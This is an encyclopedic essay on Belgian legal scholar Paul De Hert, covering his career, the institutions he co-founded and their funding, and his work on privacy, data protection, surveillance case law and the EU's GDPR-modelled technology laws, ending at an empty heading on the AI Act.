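# Paul De Hert: career and work on privacy, data protection and AI law

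## Training, university posts and the institutions he helped to found

Paul De Hert is a Belgian legal scholar who writes on human rights, criminal law, and the law of privacy and technology. He is a full professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), a Dutch-speaking university, and an associate professor at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Lawyers and regulators read him mostly for his collaborative work. He developed a theory of privacy and data protection with Serge Gutwirth, a legal theorist and now emeritus professor at the VUB. He writes an ongoing critique of EU technology law with Vagelis Papakonstantinou, a professor of data protection law at the same university. He has also written with several co-authors on automated decisions and on whether AI systems should have legal personality. His record on FRIS, the Flemish research portal, lists 644 publications and 87 research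 projects.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in 2016 and has applied since 2018, is the EU's main law on the use of personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. It gives rights to the data subject, the person whom the data concern, and puts duties on the controller, the body that decides why and how to use the data. In each member state, an independent public body, the data protection authority, enforces these rules. It hears complaints, investigates and can impose fines. Several authorities must work together on cases that cross borders. The EU hopes to settle the problems in such cases with a new regulation on procedure, which came into force on 1 January 2026, as Pliauškaitė (2026) reported in a column for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's regulation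 on artificial intelligence, in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024 and amended it in 2026. It bans a few uses of AI and sets conditions for others that carry a high risk.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights is much older than either law and comes from the Council of Europe, a separate organisation that also includes many states outside the EU. The article protects private and family life, home and correspondence. A public authority may interfere with them only if the law provides for it and it is necessary in a democratic society for a purpose such as national security or the prevention of crime. De Hert was working on the Convention and on police powers long before the GDPR existed.

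### Studies and early research

Between 1985 and 1992 De Hert studied law at the VUB, philosophy at the Université Libre de Bruxelles (the VUB's French-speaking counterpart) and religious sciences at the Katholieke Universiteit Leuven. Tilburg University's first-person profile, *dr. Paul de Hert*, also describes his legal research from 1990 to 1999 on policing, video surveillance and cooperation between states in criminal matters. In it he counts himself among the first legal scholars in the world to publish on closed-circuit television, a claim the dates make plausible.

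His book on the European Convention on Human Rights appeared in 1998. In 2000 he defended a doctorate in law, *Early Constitutionalism and Social Control*, under Bart De Schutter of the VUB. In it he compared eighteenth- and twentieth-century constitutional thought and examined how well each stands up to modern surveillance. He carried this interest in constitutional theory into his work with Gutwirth.

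De Hert has continued to work on criminal law alongside data protection. His Tilburg profile lists a long recent study of European case law on surveillance under Article 8. FRIS also lists him on a project, running since January 2023, about how codes of criminal procedure should deal with digital investigation methods. The project combines criminal procedure, data protection law and human rights law, as his work generally does.

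### Posts in Brussels and Tilburg

Online sources give conflicting titles for De Hert. Privacy Salon's *Our Board*, for instance, still lists him as co-director of two VUB bodies, the Brussels Privacy Hub and the research group on Law, Science, Technology and Society (LSTS), although he has given up both posts.

It is unclear whether De Hert is still vice-dean of the VUB's Faculty of Law and Criminology. A notice of 8 September 2021 on the Brussels Privacy Hub's archived news page (2022) gives his appointment as vice-dean as a reason he left the Hub's board. The title still appears in LSTS's *Paul De Hert*, the VUB's own undated profile, and in HPNLU's *Prof (Dr.) Paul De Hert*, a page from an Indian law university that dates from 2023 or later. The most recent biography, Universidade Católica Portuguesa's *Paul De Hert*, accompanies his 2025-26 research fellowship in Lisbon. It omits the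 vice-deanship, which suggests that his term has ended.

The table lists his main posts in order. The VUB affiliation dates come from FRIS, those for the Hub and the vice-deanship from the Hub's notice, and the rest from the Lisbon biography.

| Post | Dates |
|---|---|
| First affiliation at the VUB, in comparative and European law | January 1999 |
| Head of the Fundamental Rights Research Centre, VUB | since January 2000 |
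| Member of LSTS, VUB (for some years also its co-director) | since November 2003 |
| Head of the Department of Interdisciplinary Studies of Law, VUB | January 2004 to April 2020 |
| Co-director of the Brussels Privacy Hub, VUB | 2014 to October 2021 |
| Vice-dean, Faculty of Law and Criminology, VUB | in office from 2021; not listed in 2025-26 |
| Scientific Committee, EU Agency for Fundamental Rights | since 2023, for a five-year term |
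| Associate professor, Tilburg University | current in 2025-26 |
| Research fellow, Universidade Católica Portuguesa | 2025-26 |

De Hert holds chairs in Brussels in criminal law and in international and European criminal law. He previously taught human rights, legal theory, the history of constitutionalism and constitutional criminal law there. He teaches his course on privacy and data protection, the subject through which he became known abroad, in Tilburg. He has also worked at Leiden.

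De Hert has run the Fundamental Rights Research Centre, the VUB's research group on human rights and constitutional law, for longer than he has held any other post. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, in Vienna, advises the EU and its member states on the rights in the EU Charter. Its Scientific Committee of outside experts oversees the quality of the agency's research.

### The research groups, the conference and the Hub

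LSTS brings together lawyers, philosophers and social scientists to study how law and technology affect each other. LSTS's *Members* lists Gloria González Fuster as director, five professors including De Hert and Papakonstantinou, and about forty researchers. Smaller laboratories within the group work on health and ageing, impact assessments, and cybersecurity. Papakonstantinou directs the cybersecurity laboratory, called the Cyber and Data Security Lab, according to TU Darmstadt's *Speaker BIO*. De Hert has long been a professor at LSTS and was a co-director until 2022 at the latest.

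Its Dutch counterpart is the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society (TILT), where De Hert is an associate professor. TILT's director, Ronald Leenes, works on what he calls techno-regulation, the steering of people's behaviour through the design of technology, and has edited several books with De Hert.

People in the field know De Hert best for Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP), an annual conference in Brussels that puts academics, regulators, companies and campaigners on the same panels. CPDP dates its beginnings to 2007 and credits research groups at the VUB, the Université de Namur and Tilburg University, so "one of the founders" is a safer description of De Hert than "the founder", which his biographies use. According to CPDP's *Organisation 2025*, he directs the conference with Dara Hallinan, a legal academic at the research institute FIZ Karlsruhe who took his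 doctorate at the VUB.

The conference has grown. De Hert's Tilburg profile lists 85 panels, 300 speakers and 1,400 participants for the latest edition at the time it was written. Digital Watch's *Europe's digital crossroads* (2026) reports about 150 panels over three days at the nineteenth edition, in May 2026. Of these, 33 covered data protection, 26 covered AI and another 12 covered the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package of proposals to simplify EU digital law. Short films, artworks, radio programmes and book launches ran alongside the panels.

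Much of that side programme comes from the Privacy Salon, a non-profit organisation that De Hert founded in 2014 with Rosamunde van Brakel and Ulrich Seldeslachts. It aims to inform the general public, policy makers and industry about the social and ethical questions that new technologies raise, largely through exhibitions and cultural events. It also has the more important job of handling CPDP's money.

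In the same year, De Hert founded the Brussels Privacy Hub at the VUB with Christopher Kuner, who was then teaching data protection law at several universities and working as senior privacy counsel in the Brussels office of the American law firm Wilson Sonsini Goodrich & Rosati. Unlike LSTS, which covers law and technology in general, the Hub works only on privacy and data protection, and it aims its research at the people who make and apply EU rules. It publishes working papers, runs a summer academy, and has worked with the International Committee of the Red Cross on the use of personal data in humanitarian aid. It also holds the yearly Brussels Privacy Symposium with the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank whose members include companies. At the Hub's first public event, an October 2014 workshop on the draft GDPR, De Hert spoke on the neglected use of criminal penalties in data protection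 law.

De Hert stepped back as co-director in October 2021 but stayed on as a core member. Gianclaudio Malgieri, a legal scholar with a doctorate from the VUB, took his place beside Kuner. As co-chairs of the Hub, Malgieri and Kuner convened that November's symposium with Jules Polonetsky, chief executive of the Future of Privacy Forum. Kuner, who had already spoken of retiring, remained a director until 2023, according to The Org's *Christopher Kuner*. Malgieri is now a professor at Maastricht and honorary director of the Hub, according to Maastricht University's *Our experts*. The current co-director is Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon, professor of IT law at the VUB, according to LSTS's *Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon*. She spoke for the Hub as co-director on the opening night of CPDP 2026, according to CPDP's *Tuesday 19 May I Opening Night & Pre-events*.

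### Who pays for the Hub and for CPDP

Kuner wanted the Hub to provide "a more objective, neutral platform" for legal questions, which he had found lacking while the GDPR was going through the EU institutions. Companies had lobbied for looser rules, and activists had pressed for stronger protection. He told the IAPP that officials kept receiving papers from companies and business associations and wished these were more objective. The Hub would therefore have no agenda set in advance and would not lobby. It would take money from varied public and private sources to stay objective.

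While De Hert was still a director, the Brussels Privacy Hub stated on its funding page that Google had always been its largest private donor, but gave no amount. The page listed the resources of LSTS first among the Hub's means, followed by research projects, donations, and income from teaching, which included a programme for lawyers at Deloitte in Amsterdam. Most members of the Hub were on the VUB's payroll, although the Hub could use outside money to cover salaries and doctoral positions.

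According to the same page, donors give without restrictions. When a funder sponsors specific research, a written agreement must guarantee academic independence, and the VUB's legal department examines and signs it. The Hub refuses any grant that would limit its ability to carry out research.

These rules adequately address the worry that a donor might dictate a conclusion, but they can do less about the choice of subjects. A centre that hopes for another gift next year may avoid certain questions without being asked to, and Google is one of the companies with most at stake in how authorities interpret the GDPR. There is a little evidence that the Hub has not avoided such questions. In September 2020 it published a working paper by Angela Aguinaldo and De Hert on the dealings between European police forces and American data companies, subtitled *A Decade of Cooperation Free from Law*. That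 subtitle is unlikely to please a Silicon Valley donor, but one paper cannot settle the matter.

The symposium's sponsors since 2016 have included Microsoft, Deutsche Telekom, SAP and Mastercard, whose chief privacy officer had joined the Hub's advisory board at the start. The Hub's rules bar sponsors from helping to organise the programme but let them show their material during coffee breaks. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Brussels Privacy Symposium 2025*, the technology investment group Prosus paid for the lunch, and its head of privacy and AI governance helped to lead one of the three workshops, on AI agents under the GDPR and the AI Act. This did not break the rule, since leading a workshop is not the same as organising the programme, but participants may have found the difference hard to see.

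CPDP takes industry money more openly. Its largest sponsorship package costs €36,000. No single sponsor may cover more than 7.5% of the cost of the conference, and private companies together may not cover more than 49%. The rest comes from participants' fees, fees from institutions that hold panels, and grants. Since 2016 the organisers have published the names of sponsor-supported speakers and of sponsors that organise panels. They may add a speaker to a panel that looks one-sided. They may also reject a sponsor if its main business conflicts with the aims of the conference, or if its presence would drive other participants away.

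CPDP's sponsors in 2026 included Google, TikTok and Apple, alongside the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights and the VUB. Google set up a photo booth where visitors could alter their pictures with its AI model. The limits on money do not cover this kind of presence and are not meant to. CPDP describes itself as a place where different voices meet, and on that view a privacy conference would be worse without the companies that hold most of the data. That argument is reasonable for a forum, but it would be weaker for a research centre, which has to reach its own conclusions.

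Supervision is the weaker part of the arrangement, because it comes from colleagues rather than outsiders. The Programming Committee checks CPDP's accounts and answers to a Scientific Committee of academics, which meets once a year and takes up any questions from outside about funding. De Hert is a director of the conference and in 2025 also sat on both committees, so he was one of the people he had to account to. The conference's finances also run through an organisation he co-founded. Other academics sit on the committees too, and there is no sign that anything has gone wrong.

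### Editorial work

De Hert sits on the boards of several journals, including *Criminal Law & Philosophy* and *Computer Law & Security Review*, which has published many of his articles with Papakonstantinou and others. He is co-editor-in-chief of the *New Journal of European Criminal Law* and of a book series on supranational criminal law. From 2010 to 2018 he was chief editor of the *Tijdschrift voor Mensenrechten*, the legal journal of the Flemish human rights league. He has also served on the league's board.

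The CPDP books have probably done more for his standing than any of these. Since 2008 he has edited a volume almost every year with Gutwirth, Leenes and others, first for Springer and now for Hart, where he is the series editor. His VUB profile points to the books' sales, citations and downloads and credits them with helping to make data protection law an academic discipline. That is not an independent assessment, but the series does reflect the field's changing interests. The 2025 volume, for example, is *Data Protection, Privacy and Artificial Intelligence*.

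## Privacy as a shield and data protection as a check on power

De Hert subtitled his doctorate on constitutional thought and surveillance *Liberal Democracy Hesitating between Rights Thinking and Liberty Thinking*. A chapter he later wrote with Gutwirth is the best guide to this contrast. Someone who thinks in terms of liberty starts from a free individual and asks, each time the state interferes, whether the interference prevents harm to others. The answer depends on the case, and the individual may consent to the interference. Someone who thinks in terms of rights wants the constitution or the legislature to weigh the interests beforehand and set a rule. If the police enter a house without a warrant, the owner only has to prove that the police broke the rule, not that the entry caused harm.

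Rights make outcomes more predictable, but they also let the lawmaker decide for the individual, sometimes overriding the individual's consent, and the lawmaker may write in generous exceptions. Benjamin Constant (1767-1830), a French liberal on whom De Hert has written at length, is closer to liberty thinking. He held that no government could be certain what a good life is, and he wanted to test everything from criminal law to army recruitment by the harm it prevented. The European Convention on Human Rights takes the rights-based approach, listing rights and, for some of them, permitted exceptions.

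### Opacity tools and transparency tools

In *Privacy, Data Protection and Law Enforcement*, a chapter first published in 2006, Gutwirth and De Hert (2021) argue that democratic constitutional states have invented two kinds of legal tool for controlling power. Opacity tools bar both the state and private parties from some part of a person's life, usually with exceptions. Transparency tools apply to power that society has already accepted, and require whoever holds it to meet certain conditions, explain what they do and submit to checks.

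The authors do not use "opacity" to mean secrecy. A person who dresses oddly in the street hides nothing but still has a claim to be left alone. An opacity tool also does not have to be a human right. In Belgium, an investigating judge has a central role in criminal inquiries, although the constitution does not mention one. The authors count this judge as an opacity tool because the office reflects a firm choice to give the private sphere special protection.

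They place privacy among the opacity tools because Article 8 starts from a prohibition. They also have a political reason, drawn from Michel Foucault. In his account, power works by steering people who could have acted otherwise, and privacy gives legal recognition to their resistance. People who know someone is watching them must either conform or risk reprisal, and citizens who always conform contribute little to a democracy. They admit, however, that privacy is a fairly weak right and that no part of it takes absolute precedence over other interests.

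Data protection assumes that tax offices, employers and hospitals need personal data, so it permits them to use it and regulates how. The authors were writing about the Data Protection Directive of 1995, the GDPR's predecessor, which required a legal ground for every use of data. That requirement made it look like a prohibition, but one of the grounds was the controller's own "legitimate interests", unless the data subject's rights outweighed them. The authors thought this ground wide enough to cover every conceivable business interest, and the GDPR has kept it.

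They do not consider data protection inferior to privacy. The question of whether a practice affects privacy is vague, but it is usually easy to tell whether someone is processing personal data, which can include images, sounds, DNA and even smells. They doubt that courts deciding privacy cases one at a time could ever produce as full a list of rights and duties as data protection law provides.

### How to choose

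Transparency tools are the default for all processing of personal data. A legislature should turn to an opacity tool when a practice threatens the conditions of a person's autonomy, since both personal development and political participation depend on it. Gutwirth and De Hert offer five pointers, which they call only a beginning of an answer:

- The practice intrudes on what the inviolability of the home protects, including the feeling of being at home, which people may also need online.
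- It affects another firmly rooted right, such as the confidentiality of correspondence. Belgian employers, for example, may check where an employee's emails go but may not read them.
- It carries a risk of discrimination, as the use of data on health, religion or ethnic origin does.
- It threatens behaviour that people need in order to become free and equal citizens.
- Society has an interest in ending a long dispute and making the law certain.

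The last pointer is much looser than the others, since almost any controversy about technology could satisfy it. The authors' modest example of a debate closed in this way is the EU's 2002 ban on unsolicited marketing mail.

The two tools also depend on each other. Transparency requires at least one prohibition, because nobody can check a use of data that they do not know about. The authors therefore conclude that the law must forbid secret processing.

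### Cameras in the street and lists of passengers

If the police wanted to put cameras in a residential street, an opacity rule would forbid them to film inside the houses and might also forbid them to point a camera at a front door. Italy, France and the Netherlands passed short criminal provisions against visual intrusion in the early 1970s. A transparency rule would let the police film the street itself if they gave a reason, put up signs, informed a supervisory body and let people see recordings of themselves. France added rules of this kind in 1995, making it a crime to run cameras without first notifying a control board or to refuse people access to the images.

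With the transparency rule alone, the police would meet most of the law's requirements by putting up signs and keeping their records in order. A camera aimed at a bedroom window might still be unlawful because it is disproportionate, but someone would have to argue that in each case. The larger question of whether the street should have cameras at all might never come up.

In 1994 Belgium's justice minister refused to ban particular uses of cameras, for fear of hindering legitimate ones. The data protection authority, which had only a general 1992 act to apply, then put much the same bans on filming private spaces into its own recommendations. Gutwirth and De Hert take this as evidence that prohibitions and transparency tools complement each other. The episode also suggests that a regulator with only transparency tools will end up making prohibitions itself, with less democratic authority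 than a parliament.

The authors' other example is CAPPS II, an American plan to score every air passenger on data such as credit history, criminal records and travel patterns. A green code on the boarding pass meant routine security, yellow meant extra checks, and red kept the passenger off the plane. From March 2003 the US authorities had access to the passenger records of most European airlines. European data protection authorities objected early but could not stop it. The authors think Europe used transparency tools where it needed an opacity tool, and so avoided the question of whether it wanted this kind of data mining at all.

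They hoped that the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg would answer that question in a case brought by the European Parliament. In May 2006 the Court annulled the EU's agreement with the United States because it rested on the wrong legal basis, but did not rule on the privacy arguments.

### The courts and the missing "no"

Gutwirth and De Hert make a similar complaint about the European Court of Human Rights. Article 8 sets two main conditions, a basis in law and necessity in a democratic society, and only the second concerns whether a power should exist at all. Yet the Court has decided many of its cases on the legal basis alone, and when it finds that basis inadequate, it often does not examine necessity.

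Since Kruslin and Huvig, two French telephone-tapping cases of 1990, the Court has required the legal basis for tapping to specify whom the police may tap, for which offences and for how long, what records they must keep and when they must destroy them. The authors welcome these safeguards but fear that any tap that meets the conditions will come to seem legitimate, with "too much 'yes, if' and a lack of 'no'". A state can always satisfy a formal requirement by writing a longer statute.

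The chapter cites the legal scholars Françoise Tulkens and Sébastien Van Droogenbroeck, who saw advantages in this turn to procedure. A court that reviews procedure keeps its distance from the facts and leaves more room for national decisions. Gutwirth and De Hert accept this. They also concede in a footnote that judges who rule on the substance of a right must first decide which values the Convention serves, and that it could be read as a charter for a minimal liberal state or for a more communal one. This is probably the hardest problem for their proposal, because a court that says "no" to a parliament has to defend its own view of democracy.

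In *Data Protection in the Case Law of Strasbourg and Luxemburg*, De Hert and Gutwirth (2009) examined the distinction further in case law. They repeated that data subjects do not own their data and often cannot prevent others from processing it. If privacy and data protection are different tools, the judgments should reflect that, but Amann v. Switzerland (2000), one of the cases they discuss, shows that the Strasbourg court had considerably blurred the two.

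The Swiss authorities had kept a card on Mr Amann that described him as a "contact with the Russian embassy" and noted his business with a certain company. The Court held that these details concerned his private life. To support this broad reading, it cited the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention, which covers any information about an identifiable person. It then found a violation because Swiss law did not define the authorities' discretion clearly enough, and saw no need to consider anything else. The Court had thus used the privacy article as a data protection law, without deciding whether a democracy needs such cards.

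The authors had already warned in 2006 against reading too much into the judgment. In their view, the Court still distinguished between personal data that merit protection under Article 8 and data that do not. Data protection law makes no such distinction, which is one reason they welcomed the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights of 2000. The Charter has one article on private life and another on personal data, and the second guarantees people access to their data, the right to have it corrected, and supervision by an independent authority. They hoped that, with data protection covered by its own article, judges might rediscover privacy as a way to block the exercise of power.

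### Who should watch the watchers

De Hert's later work on surveillance deals mostly with the conditions that he and Gutwirth had thought overrated. In a 2017 chapter, *European Human Rights, Criminal Surveillance, and Intelligence Surveillance*, Malgieri and De Hert ask whether a judge must supervise secret surveillance or whether another body will do. The European Court of Human Rights has never given a simple answer. In Klass v. Germany (1978), it accepted a system without judges. In Big Brother Watch v. the United Kingdom, on the bulk interception of communications, it explained that it usually prefers judges because people who do not know they are under surveillance cannot go to court themselves. But it had earlier accepted a British system in which no judge gave prior approval, because anyone in Britain who suspects surveillance can complain to a special tribunal.

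Malgieri and De Hert's standard is "good enough" oversight, preferably by judges. Another body can qualify if it is independent, can see the data and has the power to act on what it finds. Data protection authorities are one candidate. They also want empirical checks on whether the oversight works in practice. This is sensible, since a tribunal that looks strong in the statute may rarely rule against the security services.

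In *Article 8 ECHR compliant and foreseeable surveillance*, De Hert and Malgieri (2020) examine the quality of surveillance law. Such a law must tell people in general in what circumstances and on what conditions the authorities may listen in, but it need not let a suspect predict when they will, because that would defeat its purpose. De Hert and Malgieri describe how the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg expanded this requirement of legality from Klass onwards, and how the Court of Justice in Luxembourg then copied it.

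Under the 2006 distinction, both studies are about transparency tools. Even a good overseer only checks how the services use powers they have already been granted. This is consistent with De Hert and Gutwirth's view, since they always wanted strict conditions for powers that had passed the test of necessity. But the later work takes secret surveillance largely as given, much as the courts do.

The courts have since moved further in that direction. According to *Constitutionalizing Mass Surveillance in the EU*, the Court of Justice decided that an absolute ban on mass surveillance was unrealistic and began to define its legal limits instead. A commentator on Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law, saw both European courts retreating from their red lines and gradually accepting bulk data retention with effective guarantees. In *National Security as Exception*, Duroy and Scheinin (2026)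 still treat the "proceduralisation of privacy" in Strasbourg as an unresolved problem, twenty years after De Hert and Gutwirth used the same word. De Hert and Gutwirth's diagnosis has held up well, although the courts have not followed their advice.

### Objections

Data protection law also contains prohibitions, such as the ban on processing data about health or religion and the limits on solely automated decisions. Gutwirth and De Hert allow for this by saying that data protection belongs only "mainly" to the transparency tools. They count these prohibitions as opacity rules within it, weakened by many exceptions. Their answer works, but it means that the labels "opacity" and "transparency" fit individual rules better than whole branches of law.

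Privacy law also regulates. Article 8 lists its own exceptions, and the tapping cases set rules like those in a code of criminal procedure. The authors agree that the Court does this but argue that it should not, because the Convention has separate articles on fair trial and effective remedies. Their theory is therefore better as a standard for judging the case law than as a description of it.

A contributor to FIDIS, a European research network on identity, rejected the opposition between privacy and data protection. The contributor argued that privacy is a good, not a right, and that both prohibitions and data protection rules exist to protect it. The 1995 Directive gave this view some support, since its first article named privacy. Gutwirth and De Hert's best reply is that data protection also serves other values, such as fairness and equal treatment, and that national laws derive it from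 different principles, human dignity in Germany and liberty in France. The GDPR has since strengthened their case, because its first article refers to a right to the protection of personal data and no longer mentions privacy.

Two American writers doubted the need for opacity. David Brin, author of *The Transparent Society*, thought that an open society might do best if everyone could watch everyone else, including the powerful. He regarded privacy as a benefit that free people enjoy, while Gutwirth and De Hert consider it part of what makes people free. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued that if the police are not accountable enough for a new technology, they should be made more accountable rather than denied the technology. Gutwirth and De Hert reply that some intrusions endanger a democratic state even under the strictest supervision. Accountability works after the fact and through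 institutions, and a government that has gathered enough information about its citizens may be able to weaken those institutions.

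## The GDPR and the EU laws modelled on it

De Hert and Gutwirth developed their theory while the Data Protection Directive of 1995 was in force. When the European Commission proposed in January 2012 to replace the Directive with the GDPR, De Hert turned with Papakonstantinou to the more practical question of whether the EU was writing its data protection law well. At first they largely approved. Ten years later they still defended the GDPR but had begun to criticise the EU for copying it into other laws.

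### Two assessments of the GDPR

In *The proposed data protection Regulation replacing Directive 95/46/EC* (*Computer Law & Security Review*, 2012), De Hert and Papakonstantinou examined the basic elements of the draft Regulation, from the definition of personal data to the role of the authorities. They concluded that the draft was "a cause for celebration for human rights".

They gave more of their reasons in *The proposed Regulation and the construction of a principles-driven system* (2013), written with Gutwirth and David Wright of the London consultancy Trilateral Research. The 1995 Directive rested on the assumption that one identifiable controller ran each operation, perhaps with the help of a processor, a body that handles data on the controller's behalf. An authority could then keep a register of every operation. The internet had made this unrealistic. The Commission therefore proposed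 to drop the duty to notify the authority and rely instead on accountability, the principle that a controller must comply with the law and be able to show that it does. Before certain risky uses, the controller would also have to study the risks in a data protection impact assessment.

The four authors welcomed that the draft applied to companies outside the EU if they offered goods or services to people in the EU or monitored their behaviour. They also welcomed the right to sue in one's own country. They were more cautious about accountability, which they thought had not yet been shown to work in practice.

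Their sharpest objection concerned lawfulness. Under the Directive, a controller needed a legal ground, such as consent, and also had to respect principles such as accuracy and a fixed purpose. Some companies had argued that meeting one of these conditions was enough. A recital in the Directive had helped to rule this out, but the Commission had replaced it, and the authors feared more opportunism. The Court of Justice has since held that controllers must meet both conditions, which has largely removed that danger.

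Negotiators agreed on the final text in December 2015. In *The new General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), De Hert and Papakonstantinou suggested that its most important contribution was to be a regulation, which applies directly in every member state, rather than a directive, which sets aims that each state writes into its own law. National laws under the Directive had diverged, and Google's Street View, for example, had been received very differently from state to state. They also approved of stronger authorities with a duty to cooperate, and of the end of notification, which they considered a relic of the 1960s and 1970s.

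They thought the GDPR a sound system for protecting individuals, although they had several doubts. It kept the old roles of controller and processor, which they called an anachronism. The Commission had wanted all consent to be "explicit" but did not get this. The rules on reporting data breaches had perhaps become too flexible. They also thought the right to data portability, which lets people take their data to another service, was not strictly new, because a person who could withdraw consent at any time should have been able to achieve the same result.

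They later edited an article-by-article commentary on the GDPR with two German law professors, Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann and Gerrit Hornung. The commentary appeared in 2023.

### Act-ification, mimesis and brutality

Papakonstantinou and De Hert set out their criticism of the laws that followed in *The Regulation of Digital Technologies in the EU* (2022), an article in the journal *Technology and Regulation*. It grew out of three posts on the European Law Blog in 2021, the first of which Papakonstantinou wrote alone. They then enlarged it into a Routledge book with the same main title (2024). They describe three habits of the EU legislator:

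- Act-ification is the recent habit of giving technology laws official names, such as "Artificial Intelligence Act".
- GDPR mimesis is the copying of the GDPR's definitions, principles and supervisory bodies into other technology laws.
- Regulatory brutality is the imposing of new rules and authorities with little regard for how they fit national legal systems.

These names are not meant literally. They were coined for the blog and kept because readers understood them at once. "Mimesis" has no artistic sense here. "Brutality" is a complaint about what the laws contain, and does not mean that EU law is cruel or that anyone broke the rules for making it. National governments and the elected European Parliament both take part in passing these laws.

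Papakonstantinou and De Hert do not object to act-ification. Most EU laws have only a number and a title several lines long, and the EU's drafting guide advises against adding a short name. They think the guide is wrong, because people can only invoke a law they know exists. Under the 1995 Directive, people knew their national data protection act. An EU survey found that by 2019 more than two thirds of Europeans had heard of the GDPR.

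The article also blames act-ification for leaving states no room to adapt new rules. States lose that room because the EU chooses a regulation over a directive, whatever the law is called, so the choice of instrument is better treated separately from act-ification.

### The three-part test

Papakonstantinou and De Hert speak of mimesis only if a law resembles the GDPR in its definitions, substance and institutions. Many EU laws define their own terms or set up an authority, so neither feature is enough to prove imitation. The table shows their comparison of the GDPR with two Commission drafts.

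| | GDPR | Draft AI Act (2021) | Draft Digital Services Act (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Controllers and processors process the data of data subjects | Providers, through importers and distributors, supply AI systems to users | No resemblance |
| Substance | General principles, individual rights, accountability | Exemption for private use, certification, registration, EU representatives for foreign companies, accountability | No resemblance |
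| Institutions | National authorities and a European Data Protection Board | National authorities and a European AI Board | National coordinators and a European Board for Digital Services |

The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and other internet services. It builds on the e-Commerce Directive of 2000, and the authors think it inherited its terms and rules from that directive. The directive had no enforcement system, so the Commission borrowed one from the GDPR. *Post GDPR EU laws and their GDPR mimesis* (2021), an earlier blog post by the same authors, found "not a trace" of the data protection scheme in the Act. A year later they called the Act a case of partial mimesis, although by their own test a law that copies only the institutions does not qualify.

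They attribute the difference to the laws' purposes. In their view, legislators turn to the GDPR more when they mainly want to protect individuals from technology than when they want to regulate a market. As evidence, they point out that only three of the draft AI Act's 85 articles were about supporting innovation.

The definitions are the least reliable part of the test. De Hert and his co-author's clearest case of mimesis is the Data Governance Act, which is meant to encourage data sharing. In 2021 they matched its "data holders" with the GDPR's data subjects and its "data users" with controllers. In 2022 they reversed the pairing, and if the same terms fit both ways, the resemblance cannot be very close.

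The paper's discussion of the AI Act has a similar problem. It compares the Act's "users" to data subjects, as people affected by others' decisions. But in the draft Act, a user was whoever operated an AI system for professional purposes. If a bank used software to score loan applicants, the bank was the user, and the applicants had no defined role.

### Why copying might do harm

Papakonstantinou and De Hert warn that if all these laws came into force, the same business might have several legal roles at once. The GDPR would treat it as a controller or processor, the Data Governance Act as a data holder, and the AI Act as what they call a "developer". (The draft AI Act used "provider"; "developer" came from an earlier proposal by the European Parliament.) Each role brings its own duties, sometimes on the same subject. Lawyers were already debating how the GDPR's security requirements fitted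 with those of EU cybersecurity law.

A company can hold several legal roles without harm, since every company is also a taxpayer and usually an employer. Problems arise when two laws regulate the same act in slightly different words, and a worked example of such a conflict could have strengthened the paper's case.

Their argument about public expectations is more persuasive. People have learned from the GDPR that an authority will hear their complaint and can fine the offender, so a law that sets up a similar body without similar powers will disappoint them. The 2021 post gives the example of the European Data Innovation Board, which the Data Governance Act created. Its name is similar to that of the European Data Protection Board, whose decisions can bind national authorities, but the Innovation Board is only a group of experts.

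They also ask whether the EU should answer every new technology with another public agency, and they appeal to the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who held that rules should at least be clear, free of contradictions and possible to obey. They argue that legislators may learn from a good model but at some point have to contribute something of their own.

### Brutality and the Belgian authority

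The EU used to legislate after its member states had done so. When the 1995 Directive appeared, every member state except Italy and Greece already had a data protection act, and the EU brought these acts closer together. In newer fields the EU often legislates first. For instance, the cybersecurity directive of 2016 required each state to set up a national authority and incident response teams, although most had no comparable legislation.

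The new rules seldom override national law, since there is often none on the subject, but they still have to fit into an existing administration. Someone has to decide whether the staff of an independent agency are civil servants, and whether the agency may use investigative powers that national law reserves for other bodies. The authors admit that these matters are peripheral to the new laws, but warn that they can cause long delays for the people the laws are supposed to protect.

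Belgium is their example from data protection. Until the GDPR forced it to change, Belgium relied on criminal penalties, civil suits and an authority without coercive powers, and it had no experience with administrative fines in this field.

The example shows that the GDPR disrupted a working legal tradition, but not that Belgians were worse off, since an authority that cannot compel anyone offers weak protection. In 2016 De Hert and Papakonstantinou had praised the GDPR for strengthening the authorities and for being a regulation, the two features that forced the change on Belgium.

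Papakonstantinou and De Hert do not deny the benefits. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Roger Brownsword, between lawmakers who treat rules as means to a policy goal and lawmakers who want rules to form a consistent whole. Brutality, they argue, occurs when EU law of the first kind meets national law of the second. They call some of it "a necessary evil" if Europe is to keep up with technology, provided that it does not break the foundations of a national legal system. They would like to write this principle into EU law, but they do not specify how much disruption is tolerable.

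### The objection from product safety

The main objection to the thesis is that the Commission openly modelled the draft AI Act on EU product-safety law rather than on the GDPR. Under product-safety law, a manufacturer checks that a product such as a toy or a lift meets the requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and puts it on the market. National market surveillance authorities look for dangerous products afterwards. The draft also gave no rights to the people affected by AI systems, whereas the GDPR gives people rights over their data.

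Papakonstantinou and De Hert answer this in two footnotes. They acknowledge the similarities to product-safety law and concede that the lack of rights for users is a notable difference from the GDPR. But they argue that product-safety law does not impose accountability, does not oblige authorities to be "impartial and objective", and has nothing like the European AI Board. They consider the influence of the GDPR's rights-based approach obvious.

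The reply is most convincing on the Board. It is less convincing on accountability, because product-safety law already requires manufacturers to give authorities, on request, the documents that prove conformity. Importers, distributors and declarations of conformity, all listed as signs of mimesis, are also standard features of that law. Registration is an odd sign of mimesis too, since the GDPR abolished the general duty to notify. It is also hard to see how a law without individual rights could have a rights-based approach. The draft was probably a product-safety law with some additions from the GDPR.

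### The AI Act as adopted in 2024

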